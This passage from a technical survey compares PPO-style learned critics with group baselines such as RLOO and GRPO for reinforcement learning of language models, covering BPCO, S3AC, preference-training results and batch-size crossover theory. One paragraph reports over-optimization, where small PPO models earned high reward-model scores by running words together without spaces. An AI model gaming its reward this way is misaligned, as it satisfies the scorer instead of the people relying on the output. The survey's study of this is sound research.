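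Why it works is less clear. Four or eight positions did about as well as three, while 16 or 64 lost most of the gain, as both explanations would predict. But three *random* positions scored 36.6% on the 4B model, slightly below ordinary PPO, although they also shrink the variance term and are usually far apart. The location of the positions seems to matter at least as much as their number. Without the extra position near the end of long responses, accuracy was 44.1%, and the share of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

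The evidence on the critic itself is also incomplete. The new critic's squared error was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than that of PPO's critic at 30%, 60% and 90% of the response, but those are the positions where it was trained. In individual examples, it also followed the true value more closely at other positions. Because the training positions are set by the response's final length, whether a prefix is used to train the critic depends on how long the response turns out to be. If long responses fail more often, this could distort the critic's predictions.

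*TPPO* addresses the same problem by changing what the critic outputs. The critic produces one number per token, and the value of a prefix is the running total of these numbers on a log-odds scale. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, so a decisive step can add a large amount without the critic predicting the whole value again.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization, change by change

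Qi and colleagues built their method, BPCO, by modifying a standard PPO implementation one piece at a time. They ran their experiments on the 1,460 solvable problems from the previous section, and tracked performance on AIME 2025 to see whether the policy also improved on problems outside that set.

Their first change, from PPO's clipping to DPPO, made training stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99. They then kept λ at 0.99 because bootstrapping exposes any remaining fault in the critic.

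The next fault was that predictions left the range of possible rewards. An ordinary value head can output any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1 and the true value must lie between them. BPCO passes the head's output $z$ through a function that can't leave the range:

$$\hat V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\Big)$$

With this bound in place, the extreme predictions disappeared and the training reward approached 100%.

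The third change was Yuan and colleagues' separate λ for the critic, which made learning faster and steadier.

BPCO then drops the advantage normalization used in many PPO implementations, which subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic predicts 0.99. The advantages are 0.01 for a success and −0.99 for a failure, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the division makes every update ten times larger when little remains to learn. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage negative. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved the AIME 2025 score.

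The fifth change, which is optional, adds the reference answer to the critic's input. Only the critic sees this input, so the answer doesn't leak to the policy. On the small problem set, this sped up learning, but the AIME 2025 score peaked earlier and then fell, a sign of overfitting.

The final comparison tested the length-adaptive λ, with α = 0.4 and without the reference answer. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the model learned the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy didn't fall this way, but learning was slower. With the adaptive λ, the model learned faster than with λ = 1 and overfit less than with λ = 0.99.

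### BPCO against a group baseline

Qi and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of their critic with two other methods. The first was Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The second was a critic with the earlier repairs (separate λ values and a length-adaptive λ), but with normalized advantages and without bounded predictions. Both critic methods sampled one response per prompt from 16 times as many prompts, so all three methods used the same number of responses per update. All three also used DPPO, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. At this group size, Dr. GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by 15/16, so the comparison is close to one with RLOO.

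| Model and training data | BPCO against Dr. GRPO | BPCO against the older critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 40,300 mathematics problems | better | better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 17,000 mathematics problems | better | better; the older critic stopped improving after 100 steps |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, same problems | about equal | better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended tasks graded by a rubric | faster, but Dr. GRPO caught up | faster, with a slightly higher final reward |

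BPCO was therefore consistently better than the older critic, and it matched or beat the group baseline. On the largest dataset, bounding the predictions still helped, but leaving out the normalization made only a modest difference. The reference answer also improved the AIME 2025 score there, with no sign of the overfitting seen on the small set. On the rubric task, showing the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but didn't improve the policy.

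Some of BPCO's advantage over Dr. GRPO could come from using more prompts, even if the critic contributed nothing within a response. The error formula from the section on noise gives a rough estimate of this effect. With $c_2=c_3$ and the ratio that Gong and colleagues measured on the same 17,000 problems, an exact prompt baseline with one response per prompt would have about 9% less squared error than RLOO with groups of 16. The ratio may differ for these larger models.

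Equal numbers of responses also don't mean equal resource use. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out the critic's memory and computation.

### A repaired critic at 397 billion parameters

Shen and colleagues applied the repairs to much larger models in October 2026. Their method, S3AC, uses separate λ values, the length-adaptive formula and critic pretraining, but it changes the pretraining data. VC-PPO pretrains the critic on responses from the initial policy, whose long responses are rarely correct. Only 5% of the initial 35-billion-parameter policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% late in training. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses could learn to predict failure from length alone.

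S3AC therefore pretrains its critic on responses from policies of different strengths. The final average on seven benchmarks was 80.8%, compared with 79.9% when the critic was pretrained only on responses from the initial policy. The broader data also contained five times as many responses, so variety may not be the only reason for this small gain.

Shen and colleagues also found that in the first updates, the new value head accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient, despite having only 2,048 parameters. Training software usually scales down the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so the head's large gradient shrank the updates to the rest of the network. Starting the head with smaller weights reduced the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of scaled-down updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but did not change the critic's final loss.

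The main experiment compared S3AC with GRPO-X, a version of GRPO with several recent improvements. Both methods sampled groups of eight responses, so the critic had no advantage in the number of prompts. S3AC scored higher at both model sizes, averaging 80.5% against 76.4% on the 35-billion-parameter model, and 87.3% against 85.1% over five benchmarks on the 397-billion-parameter model.

At 35 billion parameters, S3AC also chose its prompts by difficulty, but this explains only part of the gap. S3AC still reached 79.0% without this selection, and the run with the larger model didn't use it. Both methods made the same number of policy updates, but each S3AC update took 27% to 40% longer.

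## Comparisons in training on human preferences

Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO into language model training in 2024. They argued that PPO solves problems that don't arise in training on human preferences, where responses are short and a reward model scores each one. Later work confirms that RLOO needs fewer computing resources than PPO, but its lead in quality depends heavily on how well the PPO runs were tuned.

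### The argument against PPO

PPO comes from simulated control, where a policy starts with random parameters and gradient estimates can be extremely noisy. A language model has already been pretrained and then trained to imitate good answers before reinforcement learning begins. Ahmadian and colleagues found that, after the first token of a response, such a model (a Llama with 7 billion parameters) assigned about 60% of the probability to its most likely next token and about 90% to the top 16, out of 32,000. They infer that huge, erratic updates are unlikely, and that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on text came from models with a weak starting point.

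If the noise is mild, reducing it further isn't worth the added bias. They tested this by training the Llama model on dialogue with PPO at λ = 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell with each reduction in λ. They then kept λ at 1 and removed clipping, which had affected fewer than 5% of terms, followed by the probability ratio. The reward rose slightly.

The last premise, the whole-response view from the opening section, is that only complete responses earn a real reward, so there is no need to estimate the value of partial responses.

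### The 2024 results

The experiments used Pythia-6.9B, another open model, to summarize Reddit posts. They used both models to reply in dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Within each column of the table, all the reinforcement learning methods trained against the same reward model. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with reference summaries or, for dialogues, with the replies people had preferred. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

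| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Critic with λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without sampling new ones, so it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

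### Splitting the gap between PPO and RLOO

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The rows in between show where those points came from:

| Change | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to a critic with λ = 1 and no clipping | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Critic to a moving average of rewards | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Moving average to leave-one-out, $k=4$ | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |
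| Total | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

The first change, which keeps the critic, accounts for most of the gap on Llama. Most of this gain probably comes from giving up bootstrapping, since removing clipping alone made little difference. The λ sweep also suggests this. Both results are evidence against bootstrapping from this critic, but not against using critics in general.

The second change is the fairer test of the critic as a baseline. It replaces the critic network with the average of all rewards so far in training, a single number that does not depend on the prompt, so the critic should have done much better. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points, so the two baselines roughly tied. Either this critic had learned very little or a better baseline made little difference.

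The third change suggests that noise did matter, because comparing and averaging four responses added 6 to 9 points. This change combines a better baseline with more data, since RLOO with $k=4$ generated four times as many responses per update as the single-response methods. The extra responses can't explain RLOO's whole lead over PPO, though, because REINFORCE with a moving average used one response per prompt, like PPO, and still beat it by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

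### Was PPO well tuned?

PPO's replies on the Llama dialogue task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the critic with λ = 1 and 60.6 for RLOO. The judge had to pick the more helpful reply, which will rarely be one of about a dozen words. Bootstrapping may have caused the short replies, since a critic that undervalues unfinished text encourages the model to stop early. Still, replies this short are a reason to revisit the settings. The search over learning rates covered two values for PPO and three for RLOO.

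The PPO results can also be checked against DPO, which beat PPO in these experiments by 10 points on one dialogue task and 30 on the other. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models with both methods on identical data and found that PPO did better on average for every dataset. In *Tulu 3* (2024), PPO without much tuning scored slightly below DPO, and the developers thought more tuning could improve its score. They still chose DPO for most of their preference training because a PPO run took 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took 4 hours on one. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) attributes good PPO results to normalized advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy.

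The summarization task allows a more direct comparison. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from reward differences, includes PPO runs with three random seeds. Its PPO model with 2.8 billion parameters won 67.4% of comparisons with human-written summaries, again judged by GPT-4. Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO model was more than twice as large and won 67.6%.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarization work and documented more than 20 details that affect the outcome. With GPT as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human summaries nearly 80% of the time. *REBEL* quotes a win rate of 77.6% for this PPO model and 77.9% for RLOO with $k=4$, so PPO can match RLOO on this task.

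Training length may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues trained PPO on about a million responses, while Ahmadian and colleagues trained it on at most about 307,000 (600 updates with batches of 512).

Huang and colleagues also succeeded with λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of the reward model, two choices that later caused problems in long reasoning. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the first token still received at least about 7% of the final reward's weight.

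### The Hugging Face reimplementation

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) comes closest to a like-for-like comparison on summaries, because its RLOO runs started from the models and reward models that Huang and colleagues published. With 6.9 billion parameters and two responses per prompt, RLOO won 78.7% of comparisons, about level with PPO's 77.6% and above the 74.2% that the original RLOO paper reported with the same number of responses.

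However, Huang and colleagues' main chart uses GPT-3.5 as the judge, while Hugging Face used GPT-4. The choice of judge can change scores considerably. Before reinforcement learning, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 21.3% with GPT-4 as the judge but 33.0% with GPT-4o mini in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation. RLOO raised the first figure to 40.1%, and PPO raised the second to 64.7%. Because these scores are on different scales, neither PPO's larger gain here nor a one-point gap between papers shows which method is better.

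RLOO and PPO differ much more clearly in memory use and speed. RLOO used 50% to 70% less GPU memory than PPO. It ran twice as fast with the 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with the larger one. PPO has to hold four models in memory: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic. RLOO needs all of these except the critic.

Hugging Face also found that the mismatch between generation and training probabilities harmed RLOO more than PPO. The mismatch was larger in a common 16-bit number format. PPO clips each token's ratio separately and lost about 3% of each batch to clipping. The RLOO trainer clipped the ratio for the whole response, where the errors accumulate, and lost 20% to 40%. Taking more gradient steps per batch barely changed this share, so the cause was rounding, not movement of the policy. A share this large is plausible because token ratios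 in Hugging Face's example vary by about 5%, and independent errors of that size add up to about 36% over 53 tokens, well beyond the 20% clipping margin. RLOO reached its 78.7% despite this clipping.

### A large gap on a 70-billion-parameter chat model

The strongest result in RLOO's favour after 2024's first paper comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO and with leave-one-out REINFORCE, using the same reward model and prompts. RLOO sampled four responses per prompt. Language models judged all three benchmarks:

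| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

RLOO led by 14 points on the AlpacaEval score, which corrects for length. The correction matters because RLOO's answers were longer, and judges often favour longer answers. RLOO also reached a much higher reward during training, so the two methods differed in how well they optimized the reward, not only in how judges rated their answers.

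Wang and colleagues suspect that the critic introduced bias and instability. They did put some effort into PPO, running it twice and starting the second round from the best model of the first. Like Huang and colleagues, they started the critic from the reward model. This worked on summaries of 53 tokens, but a 2,000-character answer in English is roughly 400 to 500 tokens. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, almost none of the final reward would reach the start of such an answer, and the policy would depend on a critic that begins by undervaluing unfinished text. This would explain why PPO tied on summaries but lost badly on chat. Nobody has tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with later fixes, such as critic pretraining or λ = 1.

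*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites this result as its reason for using RLOO, and reports no PPO run. RLOO raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0 with one reward model, but only to 69.8 with another. Changing the reward model therefore changed the score by about 17 points, compared with the 26-point gap between RLOO and PPO in the earlier experiment.

A method that raises the reward faster can also degrade the outputs more when the reward model is wrong. Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest PPO models earned unusually high total rewards, yet GPT preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One had learned to run its words together without spaces. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this problem, called over-optimization, and they also had no human judges.

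### Rubrics in place of a reward model

Some newer work grades open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. This work offers little evidence on critics because it tends to use GRPO by default. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its policy with GRPO, as does every experiment in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026).

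The exception is Qi and colleagues' rubric task, where Dr. GRPO eventually caught up with their repaired critic. Like the summarization results, this suggests that a sound critic and a group baseline end up with similar performance when answers are fairly short.

### Which premises hold for long reasoning

Reasoning models also start from pretraining, so their choices are concentrated too, but the measured concentration guarantees only about a third less noise per token than a uniform choice. By the last-layer measure from the section on noise, a token whose most likely option has a probability of 60% has an expected squared score function of at most 0.64, compared with almost 1 for a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens. The true reduction may be larger. However, a reasoning response of 6,000 tokens is a hundred times as long as one of RLOO's dialogue replies, and the bound from Wei and colleagues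 allows the variance to grow in proportion to length.

Scores from a reward model are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every group gives RLOO a learning signal. With 0/1 rewards on hard problems, most groups can have identical rewards, which give it no signal.

Whether less noise is worth the added bias depends on the critic. On long reasoning tasks, Open-Reasoner-Zero did best at λ = 1, in line with the 2024 sweep, but Yuan and colleagues, using a pretrained critic, did better at lower values. The sweep on dialogue tested one particular critic, so its result may not hold for better ones.

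The finding that clipping is unnecessary depends on how often training reuses each batch. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch, while DAPO takes 16, so its policy can move much further from the one that generated the responses.

The premise about rewards holds almost unchanged here. A checker also scores only the finished answer, and in runs without a KL penalty the earlier tokens receive no reward at all. But the conclusion that unfinished responses need no values does not hold here, because a partial response has an expected final reward whether or not any reward is given at that point, and in mathematics a single step can change it sharply. VinePPO beat RLOO by estimating these changes.

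## Comparisons at different batch sizes and task lengths

Most of the comparisons so far used a single batch size, which may have determined their results. A larger batch reduces noise, the main weakness of a group baseline, but it doesn't reduce the bias that bootstrapping from a critic can add. Wei and colleagues therefore varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task together in more than 1,200 training runs, only 96 of which trained language models.

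### One update rule for all methods

All the runs used the shared update rule described earlier, and they covered three kinds of task:

| | Simulated control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Batch size $N$ | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
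| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Group baseline | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | GRPO |

PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long response, these settings give the observed reward a weight of 0.005%, 14% or 51% in the first token's advantage, so bootstrapping is heavy at α = 0.1 and light at α = 1.5. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while the group methods usually sampled 16 responses to each of fewer prompts.

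None of the runs was labelled RLOO, but the control runs effectively tested it. They used Dr. GRPO, whose advantages differ from RLOO's by a constant factor. That factor had no effect because each update moved the parameters by a fixed distance, regardless of gradient size. The language-model runs used GRPO with division by the standard deviation. In the mathematics runs, the group size was $\sqrt N$, up to a maximum of 16. The two smallest batches therefore had groups of two and four, where the division does little more than rescale the advantages. With groups of 16, it can give one mixed group about twice the weight of another.

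### Alignment and noise scale

With optimizers such as Adam, the length of the gradient has little effect on the update, so Wei and colleagues compare directions. They use the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

An estimator's alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between its average gradient, $\mu$, and the true gradient. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance per response divided by $\|\mu\|^2$, which extends a measure from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) to biased estimators. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues) splits GRPO's noise into variation between prompts and variation between responses to the same prompt.

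With $N$ responses, the expected squared length of the estimate is $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/N)$, because noise makes the estimate longer. Its average component along the true gradient is only $c\|\mu\|$, because the noise averages out. Dividing this component by the typical length gives an approximation for the expected cosine similarity:

$$\mathbb E[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}}$$

When $N$ is much smaller than $\nu$, the similarity is about $c\sqrt{N/\nu}$, so quadrupling the batch size doubles it. As $N$ grows, the similarity approaches its upper limit, $c$.

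RLOO and Dr. GRPO both have an alignment of 1, because the factor $(k-1)/k$ shortens the average gradient without turning it. At the same group size, they also have the same noise scale. A bootstrapping critic usually has a lower alignment, and it can still be ahead at small batch sizes if it has much less noise. Setting the two similarities equal gives the batch size at which the methods cross:

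$$N^*=\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\text{group}}-c_{\text{group}}^2\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{group}}^2-c_{\text{PPO}}^2}$$

### A crossover with invented numbers

Suppose RLOO has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$, and a heavily bootstrapped PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$. These values are invented. The methods then cross at

$$N^*=\frac{0.64\times400-1\times100}{1-0.64}=\frac{156}{0.36}\approx433$$

With lighter bootstrapping, PPO might have $c=0.95$ and $\nu=200$, which moves the crossover to about 1,651 responses.

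| $N$ | RLOO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 1,651 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Heavy bootstrapping gives the best direction in the smallest batches and by far the worst in the largest. Light bootstrapping stays close to RLOO even after the crossover, so a training experiment might not detect a difference there. At λ = 1, PPO also has an alignment of 1. If its critic reduces the noise at all, its curve never crosses RLOO's, though the gap shrinks towards zero as batches grow.

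### Why noise can grow with length

The opening section gave Wei and colleagues' bound on the variance of a plain REINFORCE estimate, $C$ times the number of tokens $T$, where $C$ limits the expected squared size of each token's gradient. The sizes simply add up because each token's gradient averages zero given the text before it, so the gradients are uncorrelated. For the noise scale, the bound becomes

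$$\nu\le\frac{CT}{\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2}-1$$

If both methods' noise scales grew in proportion to task length, the crossover would grow in the same proportion. In the invented example, a task eight times as long would move the crossover from 433 to about 3,500 responses.

The bound doesn't cover group baselines or bootstrapping. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Wei and colleagues measured Dr. GRPO's noise scale as 144 with 5 actions, 1,949 with 25 and 4,032 with 200. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, the values were 13, 447 and 533. The Pendulum policies came from runs with a different batch size at each length, so length may not explain all of the increase in that task.

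### Results in simulated control

In the control tasks, the software added up the usual reward for each action, scaled the total to between 0 and 1, and returned it only at the end. The table gives the smallest batch size from which Dr. GRPO stayed ahead or PPO no longer led. Wei and colleagues count a method as leading when the difference is more than twice its standard error.

| Task and length | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
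|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | Dr. GRPO leads from 4 | Dr. GRPO leads from 4 | Dr. GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | Dr. GRPO leads from 256 | Dr. GRPO leads from 1,024 | Dr. GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | Dr. GRPO leads at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | Dr. GRPO leads from 16 | Dr. GRPO leads from 16 | Dr. GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | Dr. GRPO leads from 4,096 | tie at 16,384 | PPO leads at 16,384 |
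| HalfCheetah, 200 | no PPO lead from 256, tie at 65,536 | PPO leads at 65,536 | PPO leads at 65,536 |

The group baseline generally needed larger batches on longer tasks. It did worse in HalfCheetah, which has six controls, than in Pendulum, which has one. On the longest HalfCheetah task, it never outperformed any version of PPO.

PPO kept its lead without bootstrapping. With λ = 1, it scored within 0.004 of the α = 1.5 version at every batch size, so a baseline that changes during the episode was enough to produce the lead.

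However, this critic had an unusual advantage because its input included the reward accumulated so far, which the policy couldn't see. Late in an episode, most of the final score is already settled, and the critic can subtract that part almost exactly. When a program checks only the final answer, there is no running total, so these results may overstate how much a critic helps in mathematics.

### Measuring the gradients

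To test the theory directly, Wei and colleagues froze control policies at several points in training and estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes, using leave-one-out with very large groups. They estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 episodes and used the formula to predict the cosine similarity at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

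In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than Dr. GRPO in all 90 comparisons after the start of training, but a lower noise scale in only 66. In the other 24, the critic made the estimated direction worse at every batch size. Heavily bootstrapped PPO lost more alignment as training went on. These measurements cover single updates at a fixed policy, with one training run per setting, so they aren't enough to predict exactly where two training runs will cross.

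### Results in mathematics

The mathematics runs trained on 10,000 problems with a 0/1 reward. Before training, the model averaged 20.0% on five test benchmarks. The averages after training were:

| $N$ | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
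| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best PPO version led by 2.7 points at $N=4$ and 1.9 points at $N=16$. Choosing the best of three versions slightly overstates PPO's advantage, since their average lead was 2.0 and 1.4 points. At 1,024 responses and above, GRPO clearly beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and led or tied the other versions.

Much of PPO's lead in the smallest batches could have come from a critic that had learned only how hard each prompt was, so the lead doesn't show that the critic judged individual tokens well. This is possible because GRPO's groups in those batches had only two and four responses. By the earlier error formula for RLOO, estimating the baseline from groups that small adds about 100% and 33% to the response noise.

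The critic also received the reference answer and a solution, which the policy did not. To measure the effect, Wei and colleagues repeated the α = 1.5 runs with a critic that received only the policy's inputs. For batches of 16 to 4,096, accuracy with the two critics differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out training problems and 0.3 points on the test average. The extra information improved the critic's predictions mainly late in a response, so better predictions there seem to have done little to improve the policy.

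The theory doesn't fit these results easily. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and found a noise scale above 60,000 responses at every checkpoint after the first few updates. With that much noise, the expected cosine similarity at $N=4{,}096$ is at most about 0.25, and a batch of 1,024 still counts as small. If PPO had an alignment of 0.8 and crossed GRPO at a batch size of 1,024, then by the formula, PPO's similarity in the smallest batches would be only 0.5% higher than GRPO's. That seems too little to explain a two-point lead.

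Adam may account for part of this discrepancy, because it averages over roughly the last ten gradients, which makes the effective batch larger. The two experiments also used different models and problems. The ties at large batch sizes may also partly reflect a limit on what the model could learn in 800 updates. GRPO's test average didn't improve when the batch grew from 1,024 to 4,096. On the held-out training problems, which Wei and colleagues also used to choose checkpoints, PPO with α = 1.5 was still 0.7 points ahead at 4,096.

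### Results with terminal agents

The terminal agents ran commands in an isolated Linux environment, and hidden tests scored the final state of the system. The scores below are averages over two test benchmarks. The initial model's average was 18.0%.

| $N$ | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

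PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods finished within 0.6 points of each other at the largest. GRPO therefore needed a larger batch to catch up than it did in mathematics, which fits the idea that a critic helps more on longer tasks. But the two settings also differ in model, reward and number of updates.

Each result comes from one training run, and the standard errors reflect only repeated testing of the finished model. The largest lead looks unreliable because, at $N=512$, PPO with α = 1.5 was 5.9 points ahead on the test benchmarks but only 0.8 points ahead on 500 held-out tasks like those in training. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size, because both PPO versions beat GRPO on both sets of tasks at the two smaller batch sizes.

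The number of tasks per update may explain part of the lead. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each task, so its two smaller batches contained 8 and 32 tasks, while PPO's contained 128 and 512. Wei and colleagues checked how group size affects the gradient in mathematics and control, but not in this comparison.

PPO's critic also had access to the grading tests and the target state of the system. The check in mathematics suggests this access may not have mattered much, but nobody repeated the check on terminal tasks, where a critic without the tests might be much worse at estimating the agent's progress.

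### The cost of the same accuracy

A critic that allows smaller batches can save more computation than it uses. On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8%, slightly above the 32.9% that GRPO scored with 512 responses per update. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run took 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run took 342.

These figures leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Pretraining a critic for a single run would bring that run's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. The estimates also leave out the processors that run the agents' commands. Processor use rises with the number of responses, so including it would favour PPO, which uses a smaller batch.

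With batches of 2,048 responses, GRPO and PPO tied on scores, but GRPO used 18% to 29% less GPU time. In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 responses had the highest test average of any run and used less computation than every run with a larger batch, though PPO was more efficient when little computation was available.

The saving depends on how much compute it takes to generate responses. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on terminal tasks, so a method that needs a quarter as many responses can train a second network and still use less GPU time overall. All these figures are estimates for an efficient implementation and exclude idle GPU time.

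### Earlier comparisons in classical control

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared PPO with several group and batch baselines in five classical control environments, with ten seeds each. PPO clearly beat all of them except in CartPole, a short balancing task. In HalfCheetah, none of the methods without a critic learned anything useful unless later rewards counted for less.

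The comparison put group baselines at a disadvantage. The environments gave rewards throughout an episode, but the group methods assigned the whole episode's advantage to every action, so actions got credit for rewards that came before them. Each group also mixed episodes from different starting states, which is like computing a language model's baseline from answers to other prompts. This may be why groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones.

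PPO also updated more often. It trained after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, while the other methods waited for complete episodes. Episodes in HalfCheetah last 1,000 steps, so PPO made about eight times as many updates there over the same total number of steps. When PPO also waited for complete episodes, it did much worse in HalfCheetah, so some of its lead may have come from the frequent updates.

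Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, got the opposite result with a better group baseline. Their method credits each action only with later rewards and subtracts the average of those rewards over the parallel episodes at the same timestep. These are the HalfCheetah scores after 200 updates:

| Parallel episodes | Group baseline | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 679 |
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 |
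| 16 | 1,000 | 736 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 |

The group baseline overtook PPO between 4 and 16 episodes. PPO's score fell from 1,346 to 736 over the same range, which suggests that chance had a large effect, since each score comes from only four training seeds. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the group baseline overtook PPO between 16 and 32 episodes.

The pattern resembles Wei and colleagues' results, but the crossover comes much earlier than in their HalfCheetah runs. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. Wei and colleagues gave a single reward at the end of each episode, so all the actions in an episode shared one group advantage, as all the tokens in an RLOO response do.

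### Batch size also changes the amount of data

Wei and colleagues gave every batch size in a setting the same number of updates. In the mathematics setting, the runs with $N=4$ therefore trained on about 3,200 responses and those with $N=4{,}096$ on about 3.3 million. Where PPO led, both the batches and the total amount of data were small. The experiment doesn't compare the methods when the total number of responses is fixed and can be divided into many small updates or a few large ones.

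The language-model runs also kept the learning rate the same at every batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, instead raised it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. With this scaling, GRPO learned about equally fast per response at batch sizes from 512 to 8,192, as did PPO from 256 to 2,048 on a different model. When GRPO's batch size was doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, it needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy.

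A fixed learning rate could therefore have slowed both methods in Wei and colleagues' largest batches, and it may have been too high in their smallest. If a rate suits 1,024 responses, the matching rate at $N=4$ under the square-root rule would be one sixteenth as large. Steps that are too large probably do more harm when the gradient is noisier, so tuning the learning rate for each method might reduce PPO's lead, though nobody has tested this.

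Larger batches may also help the policy more than the critic. In the PPO runs with the square-root rule, the policy's gradient shrank as the batch grew, as expected when averaging removes noise, but the critic's gradient hardly shrank.

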